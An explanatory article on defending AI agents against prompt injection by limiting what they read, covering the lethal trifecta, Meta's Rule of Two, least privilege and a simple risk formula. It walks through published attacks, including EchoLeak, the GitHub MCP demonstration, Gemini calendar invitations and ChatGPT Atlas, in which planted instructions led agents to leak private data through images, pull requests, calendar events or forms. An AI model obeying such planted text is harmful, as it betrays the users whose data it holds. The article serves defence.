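# Limiting what AI agents read to prevent prompt injection and data theft

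## How an agent's reading can expose private data

Limiting what an AI agent reads is a security measure against prompt injection and the data theft it makes possible. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that a language model will later process. An agent here means a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as web search, e-mail, file access or a browser. An agent that reads more than its task needs takes in more text that an attacker may have written and more private data that an attacker may want. If the agent can also send information out, a single planted instruction can make it leak that data.

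A user gives the agent a task in ordinary language. The model picks a tool and its arguments, the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. This loop continues until the task is complete. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent e-mails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. To carry out that one request, the agent searches the user's e-mail, retrieves messages and writes to disk.

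A model's context is all the text and images it has available when it chooses its next step. The context includes instructions from the operator (the company or developer that deployed the agent), the user's request, and whatever the agent's tools have returned. Part of it is usually untrusted content, meaning anything that someone other than the user or the operator could have written, such as an incoming e-mail, a web page, or a customer's support ticket.

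### Indirect prompt injection

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an outsider with no access to a system could steer it by leaving instructions where the model was likely to retrieve them. They named the technique indirect prompt injection. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Their demonstrations worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on the model GPT-4, against code-completion tools, and against test applications they built. An attacker could put the instructions on a web page and raise its search ranking, send them by e-mail, or hide them in a code repository or an image. Instructions on a page open in Microsoft's Edge browser worked even when they were invisible to human readers. A short first instruction could also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

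The attack works because software joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's e-mail into one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), from which the model predicts the next token. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the form's contents as a command, but language models have no equivalent. The post gives the example of a recruiting tool that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text asking for an interview, and the model may act on it just as it acts on the recruiter's instructions.

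Developers can run software that looks for injection attempts, train models to rank the operator's instructions above anything in the data, or put markers around untrusted passages. These defences lower an attacker's odds but can't be relied on to stop every attack. Vendors of commercial filters tend to advertise that they catch 95% of attacks. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who popularised the term prompt injection in 2022, calls that a failing grade by the standards of web security, since an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways. More training doesn't reliably help either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported a case in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

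A simple ban on following instructions found in content would make an agent much less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent learns how to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation, which is outside text that changes its behaviour. An agent summarising a bug report may find that the bug depends on a second one, and a good summary will cover both. Such text differs from an attack in who wrote it and how far it changes the task, but an agent has little dependable evidence of who wrote it, and attackers exploit that. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the most effective real attacks as increasingly close to social engineering, which makes an improper request look routine. A filter that searches for "ignore previous instructions" will miss an attack written as a polite note about a delivery. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt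 injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that by December 2025 OpenAI was saying such attacks on AI browsers may never be fully solved.

### The three conditions for a theft

An attacker needs more than a successful injection to steal data. Willison wrote in June 2025 that the agent must have access to private data, take in untrusted content, and have some way to communicate with the outside. He called this combination the lethal trifecta. The third condition requires an outbound channel, which is any action by which data can reach an outsider, such as sending an e-mail or requesting a web address. If the agent loads an image from the attacker's server and the image's address ends in the text of a private message, the server's log will contain that message. Security engineers use the term exfiltration for sending private data to someone not entitled to it.

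Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, reads the existing inbox for background and sends replies. An attacker sends spam containing an instruction to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them. Email-Bot reads the spam, gathers the messages and calls its send tool.

Remove any one condition and the theft fails, each time at a different point:

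- If Email-Bot processes mail only from senders the user trusts, the instruction never enters the context.
- If it runs in a test environment with no real mailbox behind it, the instruction enters and finds nothing worth taking.
- If it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person must approve each draft, the agent may gather the data but cannot deliver it.

Meta used this reasoning in its rule of thumb for developers, which says that an unsupervised agent should have at most two of the three properties. The logic is sound, but in practice people seldom remove a property completely. An attacker can take over a trusted sender's account, and Meta itself warns that users may click through a confirmation without reading it. An agent without all three properties can still do other kinds of damage, such as giving its user a false summary.

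Willison says that when researchers have reported thefts of this type, vendors have usually closed the outbound channel. A person who connects tools from several makers to one agent has no vendor to do that. Willison is particularly worried about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging tools into language models, because it encourages people to mix tools this way. A mailbox alone meets two of the conditions for such a theft, because it contains private messages and anyone can send email to it.

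### Over-broad reading

A user might ask a mail assistant what time the plumber is coming on Thursday. The assistant searches the mailbox for "Thursday" and loads the twenty newest results in full. One is from the plumber, and the rest include a letter from a clinic, a note about a salary review, and a message from an unknown sender. This is over-broad reading, which means reading sources, records or fields that the task does not need.

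The unknown sender's message is now in the agent's context, where an instruction hidden in it can influence the agent. A search for the plumber's name would probably have left that message unopened. The clinic's letter is also in the context, so an injected instruction can make the agent use it without any further search. Neither message had anything to do with the question. A single e-mail can create both risks, as when a client writes in confidence, because the contents are private and the author is an outsider.

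The second effect does harm even without an attacker. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) uses the term data-access leakage for cases in which a system reads or transmits private information beyond what the current task needs or permits, and cites evaluations in which assistants retrieved sensitive information indiscriminately. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), a test of personalised assistants in conversation, the assistants leaked secrets in 15.28% of interactions in which nobody had asked for the secret directly. The cause was the retrieval step, which fetched records by broad similarity of meaning, so a harmless chat about a hobby or a mutual acquaintance could pull in a secret that touched on the same subject. Some of the assistants' better results came from the model declining to answer, while the retrieval step still fetched the sensitive records. A prompt injection could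 reverse those refusals, because it works by changing the model's decisions.

The 15.28% measures accidents in one benchmark, not how often an attacker would succeed, but it does show that private data can enter the context when the task doesn't call for it. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, similarly says that as agents gain broader access to tools and draw on more external sources, they become open to attack in ways that go well beyond what a single user prompt would expose.

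### Reachable, authorised and already in the context

Three different amounts of data are in play in the plumber example, and people who discuss an agent's "access" often run them together.

Reachable data is everything the agent's tools and logins would let it read, whether or not it does. Here that is ten years of mail, including every password-reset message. Authorised data is the part the agent may use for the user's task, here the plumber's messages about Thursday. Data in the context is what the agent has loaded, here twenty e-mails, most of which it was not authorised to use for the task.

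An agent can typically reach far more data than it is authorised to use. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, reports that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires, so a misdirected agent can reach well beyond its current request. Files are particularly exposed because, unlike databases, they usually carry no access rules of their own, and an agent that can open a file can read all of it. The survey also notes that more autonomous agents retrieve more than they return. For example, an agent might read twenty messages to give a one-line answer about a plumber, and the user would never learn that it had read the other nineteen.

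The gap arises because a login is tied to a person and lasts beyond any specific task. The maker of a phone app knows in advance what the app is for and can declare a fixed set of permissions, but nobody knows what an agent is for until the user gives it a task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers store code and track bugs, to say that the work is finished. The request authorises the agent to open that issue and write in its comment box, but to use nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session, even though the session gives access to everything the user has logged into. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the authorised data changes, and the system must work out the new limit when strangers' comments may already be in the agent's context.

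An attacker needs only an outbound channel to steal data already in an agent's context. If the agent can reach the data but has not read it, the injected instruction must first make the agent fetch it, which takes at least one more tool call. Software can refuse or log that call. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack over several tries.

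The principle of least privilege addresses the gap between what a program can reach and what it is authorised to use. Saltzer and Schroeder named it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where the chapter *Basic Principles of Information Protection* says that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They compare it to the military's need-to-know rule. They say its main benefit is limiting the damage from an accident or error, so it suits components like language models, whose errors nobody can rule out.

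A second old idea explains how an attacker uses someone else's access. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named that file as the place to put debugging output, the compiler wrote over it. The compiler was acting on authority from both the user and the system's owners, and as Hardy puts it, had "no way to keep them apart". His solution was to have each request carry its own permission along with the file name. David C thinks the problem is worse for language models, which he calls inherently confusable, and he doubts that any solution exists. He passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and the programmer Baibhav Bista that when a model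 processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

### Why the order of reading gives no protection

An agent that reads both private data and untrusted content is at risk whichever it reads first, because whatever enters the context normally stays there for later steps.

A user might discuss a bank statement with an agent and then ask it to look up one of the merchants. If the merchant's page contains a hidden instruction to append the conversation to a web address, an agent that follows it can expose the statement without reading any more private data, because the statement is already in the conversation. Greshake and colleagues listed the leaking of a user's chat session among the threats in 2023.

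If the agent reads the untrusted content first, an instruction in that content can direct it to look for private data. Willison imagines an e-mail that greets the assistant by its owner's name, claims the owner's permission, and asks it to forward his password-reset messages and then delete them. The instruction can also have no effect until the user opens something valuable for an unrelated reason.

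The two readings can be weeks apart if the agent has a memory that persists between sessions. An attacker can plant a false fact or an instruction there once, and the agent may act on it much later in an unrelated conversation, as David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia explains in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*. So far most demonstrations have come from researchers, and Kasabji sees little use of the technique by real attackers. Starting a fresh context between the untrusted page and the bank statement keeps the page's instructions from affecting how the agent handles the statement, as long as no memory carries them over. Blocking outbound communication also works. Meta accepts an agent that browses the web and then opens internal systems in the same session, provided it loses the ability to communicate externally when it switches.

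### Avoiding the combination or managing it

Willison advises end users who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination entirely, because he thinks nothing else will keep them safe. He acknowledges that developers who control the whole design have other ways to reduce the risk.

One objection to this advice is that it rules out most of what people want an assistant for. Ross McKerchar of Sophos, a company that sells security software, argues in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that users want an agent to read their data, understand what is going on outside and take action, which together make up the trifecta. He calls the danger "the architectural cost of usefulness" and says that pilot projects fail when their owners constrain agents too tightly, though he doesn't say how many. He wants companies to assume that an attacker will at some point control the model, and to contain the damage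 with controls outside it. Meta accepts part of this objection. It acknowledges that some requests need all three conditions, and requires human approval or another reliable check for them. It also acknowledges that some sought-after uses, such as an agent working unattended in the background, fit its framework badly. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that the company's browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it helps users get more done.

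How much these positions differ depends partly on whether a useful task can be split into stages, none of which meets all three conditions. Looking up a train and then adding it to a calendar is easy to split this way, but answering a stranger's e-mail from one's private files is not. The difference also depends on how many people are attempting attacks. McKerchar describes the threat as still mostly theoretical, based on research demonstrations, but cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the starting figure, it is hard to judge the risk to any one agent from that rise. David C considers the risk permanent and leaves the owner to judge whether it is acceptable. A language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the risk remaining after careful design.

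McKerchar acknowledges that a sandbox, which walls off the agent's process from the rest of the machine, does not protect secrets that the agent legitimately holds while it is connected to the internet. An owner who accepts all three conditions therefore still has to decide how much the agent may read.

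## What reported leaks show about unneeded reading

Researchers have published many attacks in which an agent leaks private data after its user makes an ordinary request. Four come with enough detail to compare what the task needed with what the agent read: EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot; a demonstration against the software that connects AI agents to GitHub; a flaw in how Google's Gemini handled calendar invitations; and a set of tests on seven web browsers with built-in agents. Limiting what the agent read would have stopped some of these leaks and only reduced others, depending largely on whether the task required the attacker's text.

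### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, it searches their mailbox, stored files, internal company sites and Teams chats for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's context. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that a stranger could exploit this search to leak the organisation's data by sending a single e-mail. Ravia (2025) gives Aim's own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

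The attacker's e-mail could come from any address. Aim wrote it to look relevant to many common workplace questions, so Copilot's search was likely to retrieve it when the employee later asked one. Copilot then followed the e-mail's instructions, picked out the most sensitive information in its context, and put it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without a click. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the victim would have noticed at most a broken link or image.

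Whether narrower reading would have helped depends on what the employee asked. A question about the company's leave policy requires an internal document, not outside mail. If Copilot had left outside mail out of that search, the attacker's instructions would not have entered the context. But Reddy and Gujral also give the example of an employee who asks for a summary of recent e-mails. The attacker's message is one of those e-mails, so a limit based on the task would let it in.

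In the e-mail summary case, reading less could still have made the leak smaller. Ravia says the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the whole chat history, the documents it had retrieved, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. A search that returned three documents would have given the attacker less to choose from than one that returned thirty. He calls the flaw an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is another case of the confused deputy that Hardy described.

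Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported that the company tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. It completed the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral write that the changes reportedly included options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. They acknowledge that this limit on reading may cause Copilot to miss relevant information. Before the fix, as far as Aim knew, customers' administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack.

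### The GitHub demonstration

GitHub stores code in repositories, which can be public or private. The GitHub MCP server lets an agent work in a user's GitHub account through the Model Context Protocol. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a user who has connected an agent to an account with both kinds of repository.

The user asks the agent to look at the open issues in a public repository. Issues are bug reports and requests, and anyone on GitHub can file one there. An attacker has filed one that contains instructions. The agent reads it, opens the user's private repositories, and copies information from them into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone can read it. In the demonstration, which used Claude 4 Opus, the leaked information included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America,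 and the user's salary.

Here the user had asked the agent to read the text that contained the attack. An agent that ignored issues from strangers would be of little use to a maintainer of public software. But the request had nothing to do with the private repositories. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could open them because the server works with the user's account. If the agent had only had access to the public repository, the same injection could not have made it copy from a private one.

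Invariant Labs recommends limiting agents to the repositories they need. In its example rule, once an agent has worked in one repository, the software blocks calls to any other for the rest of the session. The rule runs outside the model, so it still holds if an injection takes control of the model's decisions. But it blocks legitimate work too, such as copying a bug fix from a private repository into a public one. Ordinary access tokens can also restrict an agent, but Invariant Labs, which sells the product that enforces this rule, considers them too rigid for many uses.

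The disclosure reports no fix by GitHub. The server had worked as designed, and Invariant Labs argues that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing only the server. The demonstration used Claude Desktop, which by default asks users to approve each action, so a user who checked each one before approving it could have stopped the leak. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow" instead. Willison cites the case because a single tool supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

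### The Gemini calendar flaw

In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported that an outsider could use a calendar invitation to get details of someone's private meetings from Google's assistant, Gemini. The attacker puts instructions in the invitation's description. Nothing happens until the user asks Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they have any meetings on Tuesday. The Hacker News quotes Miggo's report at length.

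To answer, Gemini reads the calendar, including the attacker's invitation. It follows the instructions in the invitation, summarises the user's meetings for a particular day, and writes the summary into the description of a new calendar event. Meanwhile it gives the user a harmless reply. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the summary in the new event.

To answer whether a user has meetings on Tuesday, Gemini needs only the times of that day's events and perhaps their titles. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) reports that Gemini also processed attendees and descriptions. Leaving out the descriptions would have prevented the attack as Miggo demonstrated it, because the attacker's instructions were in that field. Restricting Gemini to Tuesday's events would have helped less, because an attacker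 chooses the invitation's date and can send several invitations.

Even the narrower version exposes the assistant to untrusted content, because the sender of an invitation also writes its title. A title does give an attacker less room than a description. But if the user asks what Tuesday's meeting is about, the assistant may need to read the description too.

Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it. *Google Gemini Privacy Controls Bypassed via Malicious Calendar Invites*, a security vendor's post, describes the fix as measures to stop Gemini from carrying out sensitive commands found in untrusted content. Those measures would restrict what Gemini does after reading an invitation, but Gemini may still read the description when the user's question doesn't require it.

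### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

Web browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which prevents a page from one origin from reading or changing a page from another. An origin is a combination of protocol, domain name and port, and roughly corresponds to one website. If a user has a bank's site open in one tab and an attacker's site in another, the attacker's page cannot read the account balance. The policy also covers iframes, which are pages embedded in other pages, such as many advertisements.

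A browser agent can bypass this separation because it may read content from several origins into one context. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with agents in late January and early February 2026. On the outer test page, a fictional Alice named cats as animals she liked, and on an embedded page from another origin she named horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice liked, and an answer that included horses meant the agent had read the embedded page. If an agent failed a test, they tried at least three more times in fresh chats, and they counted a behaviour as present if they saw it once.

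Four agents read the embedded page: ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, and Perplexity's Comet. Brave's Leo, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI Mode, and Atlas without Agent Mode did not, even when the embedded page came from the same site as the page containing it. But Edge's Copilot read other open tabs from different origins without asking for permission. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password that the screen showed only as dots.

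#### The theft on ChatGPT Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode. The user asked for a summary of a page that contained the attacker's instructions and had another page embedded in it. The agent included text from the embedded page in its summary and typed the summary into a form, which submitted itself to the attacker's server. The attack also worked in reverse, with the embedded page stealing from the page around it. The researchers consider this more worrying because sites now seldom let strangers embed pages that hold secrets, but a private page can easily contain someone else's advertisement.

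The demonstration used a simplified injection on the researchers' own test pages. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. That is a fair description of the test, but the test still showed that Atlas carried data from one origin to another once it followed the page's instructions. The test was not designed to find out how easily a sophisticated attacker could hijack Atlas.

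#### The preconditions in other browsers

The researchers observed the preconditions for the same theft in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, but did not carry it out. All three could read an embedded page from another origin and type text into a page when the user asked. The agents did not act on the plain instructions in the test page, and the researchers found no injection that worked on them. However, the researchers had not tried to develop sophisticated injections, because their aim was to examine how the browsers handle data. They warn that the protection in these browsers is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection.

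Brave, Google and Microsoft responded to the findings in detail. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out, and the paper reports no resulting changes to any of the products.

#### What narrower reading would have changed

An agent that read only the outer page would have avoided both versions of the Atlas theft, because it would not have read the private embedded page in one or the attacker's embedded page in the other. Firefox already applies this limit when the user clicks a button to summarise a page, sending the model the outer page's text without any embedded pages. An agent limited this way can do much less. Google has described a more flexible limit for Chrome that restricts the agent to origins related to its task.

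Such a limit must also apply when the agent opens new pages, because otherwise an injected instruction could send a logged-in agent directly to the private site. It must cover the agent's memory too. When the researchers asked Comet near the end of their tests what animals Alice liked, it listed animals from several pages they had visited earlier. A limit based on origins doesn't help when the attacker's text and the private data are on the same site. In webmail, for example, a stranger's message and a bank statement both reach the agent from the mail provider's origin.

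### The four cases compared

For the browser study, the comparison covers only the theft on Atlas.

| | EchoLeak | GitHub MCP server | Gemini calendar | ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the user asked** | A routine work question | To look at the open issues in a public repository | Whether they had meetings on a certain day | For a summary of a web page |
| **What the task needed** | Internal documents for a policy question; recent mail for a mail summary | The issues in that repository | The times, and perhaps titles, of that day's events | The text of the outer page |
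| **What the agent read or could reach** | Mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats | Private repositories in the user's account | Titles, times, attendees and descriptions | The outer page and an embedded page from another origin |
| **Where the attacker's text came in** | An e-mail from outside | An issue filed by a stranger | The description of an invitation | The outer page or the embedded page |
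| **How data went out** | The web address of an image that loaded automatically | A public pull request | A new calendar event visible to the attacker | A form that submitted itself |
| **What the vendor changed** | Microsoft fixed it on its servers and reportedly added options to exclude outside communications | No GitHub fix in the disclosure; Invariant Labs advised one repository per session | Google fixed it, reportedly by blocking sensitive commands in untrusted content | No change reported; OpenAI declined the report |
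| **What narrower reading would have done** | Prevented the leak for questions that need no outside mail; made it smaller for others | Prevented the leak of private repositories | Prevented the leak as demonstrated | Prevented the leak in both directions |

To fulfil the GitHub user's request, the agent needed to read the attacker's issue but not the private repositories. To answer the Gemini user's question, it needed some private calendar data but not the attacker's description. In both cases, narrower reading could have removed one of the conditions for a theft. If a user asks for a summary of all of this week's mail, the agent has to read both the attacker's message and the private messages that arrived that week. Narrower reading can't prevent that leak, but it can keep last year's mail and the user's other applications out of it.

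How strictly a limit must be enforced depends on when the unneeded reading happens. Gemini read the invitation's description before the attacker could influence it, so a sensible default in the calendar tool would have been enough. The GitHub agent opened the private repositories after the attacker's issue had hijacked it. By then, telling the agent to read only what it needed would have achieved little, so software outside the model would have had to refuse the call.

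### Later cases

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* describes a case from August 2026 in which an attacker could give an agent instructions through a link, without relying on anything the agent read. The security company Varonis found that the link could open Rovo, a workplace assistant, with the attacker's instructions already in the chat. If a logged-in employee clicked the link, Rovo could gather company data and use its own web research agent to send that data outside the company. Atlassian has since fixed the flaw.

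Limiting Rovo to the data the request needed would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker wrote the request. A fixed limit on the data Rovo could reach would still have reduced the damage. Rovo works across Atlassian's products and can connect to services such as Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Varonis advised customers to disconnect integrations they don't use, and to keep legal, HR, finance and incident-response material out of Rovo's reach.

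Check Point Research found that the damage from an attack on ChatGPT also depended on what the user had connected. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that an agent working for one account could pass data to another account through an internal service that both could reach. Without connected applications, the attacker could get what the victim had shared in the chat. In the demonstration, the victim had connected Gmail, and the agent retrieved e-mail data and sent it to the attacker within one turn of the conversation. OpenAI has blocked this way of passing data between accounts.

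Unneeded reading can expose secrets even without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the variables stored on the computer and leaked live passwords. Over ten sessions, the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files. A tool that returned only the setting it needed would have kept the other passwords out of its context. The account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor, so it is weaker evidence than an independent investigation.

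### Why these cases give no rate of harm

Most of these leaks are demonstrations that researchers published because they worked. Invariant Labs used demonstration repositories, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner used their own accounts and test sites. Microsoft said that EchoLeak had not affected any customers. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. This suggests that skilled people can find such flaws readily, but it doesn't show how often criminals use them against real users. Estimating that rate would require the number of attempts, including failed ones, and the number of agents in use with similar access.

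The small number of known victims is also weak evidence that theft is rare, because victims may not notice it. EchoLeak left almost no visible signs, and according to Infosecurity Magazine, the Rovo attack left records that resembled ordinary research activity. Criminal interest may be growing too. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents this way.

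Published cases are an even poorer guide to how often narrower reading works. A company whose calendar assistant never loads descriptions has no leak to report when a malicious invitation arrives, so nobody counts the success. The judgements about what narrower reading would have prevented are inferred from how the data moved. Aim, Invariant Labs and the browser researchers did not report repeating a successful attack with narrower reading to see whether it failed.

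## Working out how exposed an agent is

Published attacks show how a leak can happen, but not how likely one is for a particular agent. An agent's owner can estimate this roughly. The owner first lists everything the agent can read and every way it can send data out, then checks whether the list combines private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel. Finally, the owner estimates how often the agent's ordinary reading would lead to a hijack, in which the agent follows an injected instruction.

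### Listing sources and tools

Each source and tool gets a line on the list and is marked private, untrusted, outbound or some combination of these. The marks should cover all the data the agent can reach.

UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides about coding agents, advises making this count before a run starts rather than when a permission prompt appears. Its examples of private data include login keys, e-mail and unreleased source code. Its examples of untrusted content include the text of pull requests, web pages, and the code of packages that a project depends on. Its examples of outbound channels include pushing code to a shared repository, commenting on a pull request and publishing a package, all of which are easy to overlook for someone who thinks of sending data as e-mailing it.

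For an invented office assistant, the list might look like this:

| Source or tool | Private | Untrusted | Outbound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching and reading mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sending mail | No | No | Yes |
| Reading the calendar | Yes | Yes, because outsiders send invitations | No |
| Creating calendar events | No | No | Yes, if outsiders can see them |
| Requesting a web page | Only if the browser is logged in | Yes | Yes |
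| Listing and opening files | Yes | Yes, including the names of downloaded files | No |
| Reading error logs | Yes | Yes, where they record what visitors sent | No |
| Long-term memory | Yes | Yes, if the agent saved it after reading untrusted content | No |
| Instructions and tool descriptions from other makers | No | Yes | No |
| Showing an answer to the user | No | No | Yes, if the display loads images |

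A web request needs two marks because it both reads and sends. Its address can carry private text out, as it did in EchoLeak. Meta describes a hypothetical travel assistant that searches the web but may open only addresses that trusted sources returned, not ones it composed itself.

#### Text that owners may overlook

Some untrusted text arrives in places that nobody thinks of as content. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, classified 470 security advisories that people filed against OpenClaw between late January and mid-April 2026. OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's files, command line and messaging apps. Four of the advisories describe injections through:

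- information about a Slack channel, which OpenClaw added to the operator's instructions
- headers in logs from Sentry, an error-tracking service
- the names of linked resources, which OpenClaw displayed to the model as part of its memory
- parts of file paths

The designers had treated all four as plain information. But anyone who can name a file or cause a logged error may be able to write a few words of the agent's context. Only 11 of the 470 advisories concerned the context, so these routes were a small part of OpenClaw's problems. Still, listing them takes a few minutes, and an owner who leaves them out may wrongly conclude that an agent reads nothing untrusted.

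Short fields need a mark as well as long ones. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text on GitHub, cites demonstrations in which attackers stole credentials from coding agents through pull request titles and issue comments.

Add-ons can bring in instructions too. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a malicious tool provider can hide instructions in its tool's description, which the agent reads to use the tool. OpenClaw loads the instruction files of its add-ons, called skills, with the same authority as the operator's own text. Suwansathit and colleagues examined a skill that claimed to provide Yahoo Finance data but had no finance features. Its instructions made the agent tell users that they had to install a program, which was malware.

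#### Deciding whether a source is trusted

A source can go without the untrusted mark only if software can verify who wrote it. Thirteen of the OpenClaw advisories concerned lists of permitted senders that relied on names people could change. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, an operator might permit messages from the account with the permanent identifier "alice", but OpenClaw also accepted messages from any user who set their display name to "alice". On Telegram, a stranger could claim a username that a trusted contact had given up. The developers fixed both flaws by matching only permanent identifiers.

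An agent's exposure depends on everyone who could have written the text that reaches the model, and verifying the sender does not establish who wrote it. A colleague's verified account can forward a stranger's message, and a company's own database can contain whatever customers typed into a form.

### Applying the Rule of Two

Once the list is complete, the owner can check it against Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties in one session. The rule gives each property a letter:

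- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Property C covers outbound channels and also actions that change something without sending data out, such as deleting a message. An owner using the rule therefore needs to add these actions to the list.

The office assistant in the table has all three properties. Its mailbox supplies A and B, and web requests supply C. Meta describes three hypothetical agents that each restrict a different property. The travel assistant keeps A and B but restricts C by asking the user to confirm every booking or payment. The research assistant keeps A and C but restricts B by working in a browser without the user's saved logins. The internal coding agent keeps B and C but restricts A by filtering its data by who wrote it, and people review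 cases where the filter has blocked something harmless.

An agent often needs one of the properties to do its task. The UT Austin slides give the example of reviewing a stranger's pull request, which requires reading untrusted text. The owner can still run the agent without access to secrets or without a network connection.

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and says it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. The rule also depends on the list being right. If the internal coding agent reads error logs that nobody has marked as untrusted, it will appear to have two of the properties when it has all three.

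The rule's main limit for someone deciding how much an agent should read is that it does not measure quantity. An agent has property B whether it can open one private message or ten years of them. Cutting its reading from 200 messages to 3 does not change the result if the 3 could still include a stranger's message and something private. To see what that cut achieves, the owner needs to estimate probabilities.

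### Estimating the chance of a hijack

Suppose an agent reads *n* items in a run. Each item carries an injection with probability *q*, and the agent obeys an injection it has read with probability *s*. The chance that any one item hijacks the agent is *qs*, so the chance that it doesn't is 1 − *qs*. If the items are independent of each other, the chance of getting through all of them safely is (1 − *qs*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one hijack is therefore:

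**1 − (1 − *qs*)^*n***

When *qs* is small, this is close to *n* × *q* × *s*. Halving the number of items then roughly halves the risk.

#### An invented example

A user asks an agent for the date of a flight. One version of the agent loads the 200 most recent e-mails and looks for the answer. Another searches for the airline's name and loads 3 e-mails. For illustration, assume that 1 e-mail in 1,000 contains an injection (*q* = 0.001) and that the agent obeys 1 injection in 50 (*s* = 0.02).

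| | Reads 200 e-mails | Reads 3 e-mails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hijack in one run | 0.3992% | 0.0060% |
| Expected hijacks in a million runs | 3,992 | 60 |

The narrow search prevents more than 98% of the hijacks without making the model any better at resisting them.

#### What the formula assumes

The formula uses one *q* for every item, but a stranger's e-mail is more likely to carry an injection than a page from the company's own handbook. An owner whose agent reads several sources can give each its own *q* and *s*, work out the chance of getting through each source safely, multiply those chances together and subtract the result from 1. When the risks are small, it's enough to add up *n* × *q* × *s* across the sources. The source with the largest term is where a cut in reading would reduce the risk most.

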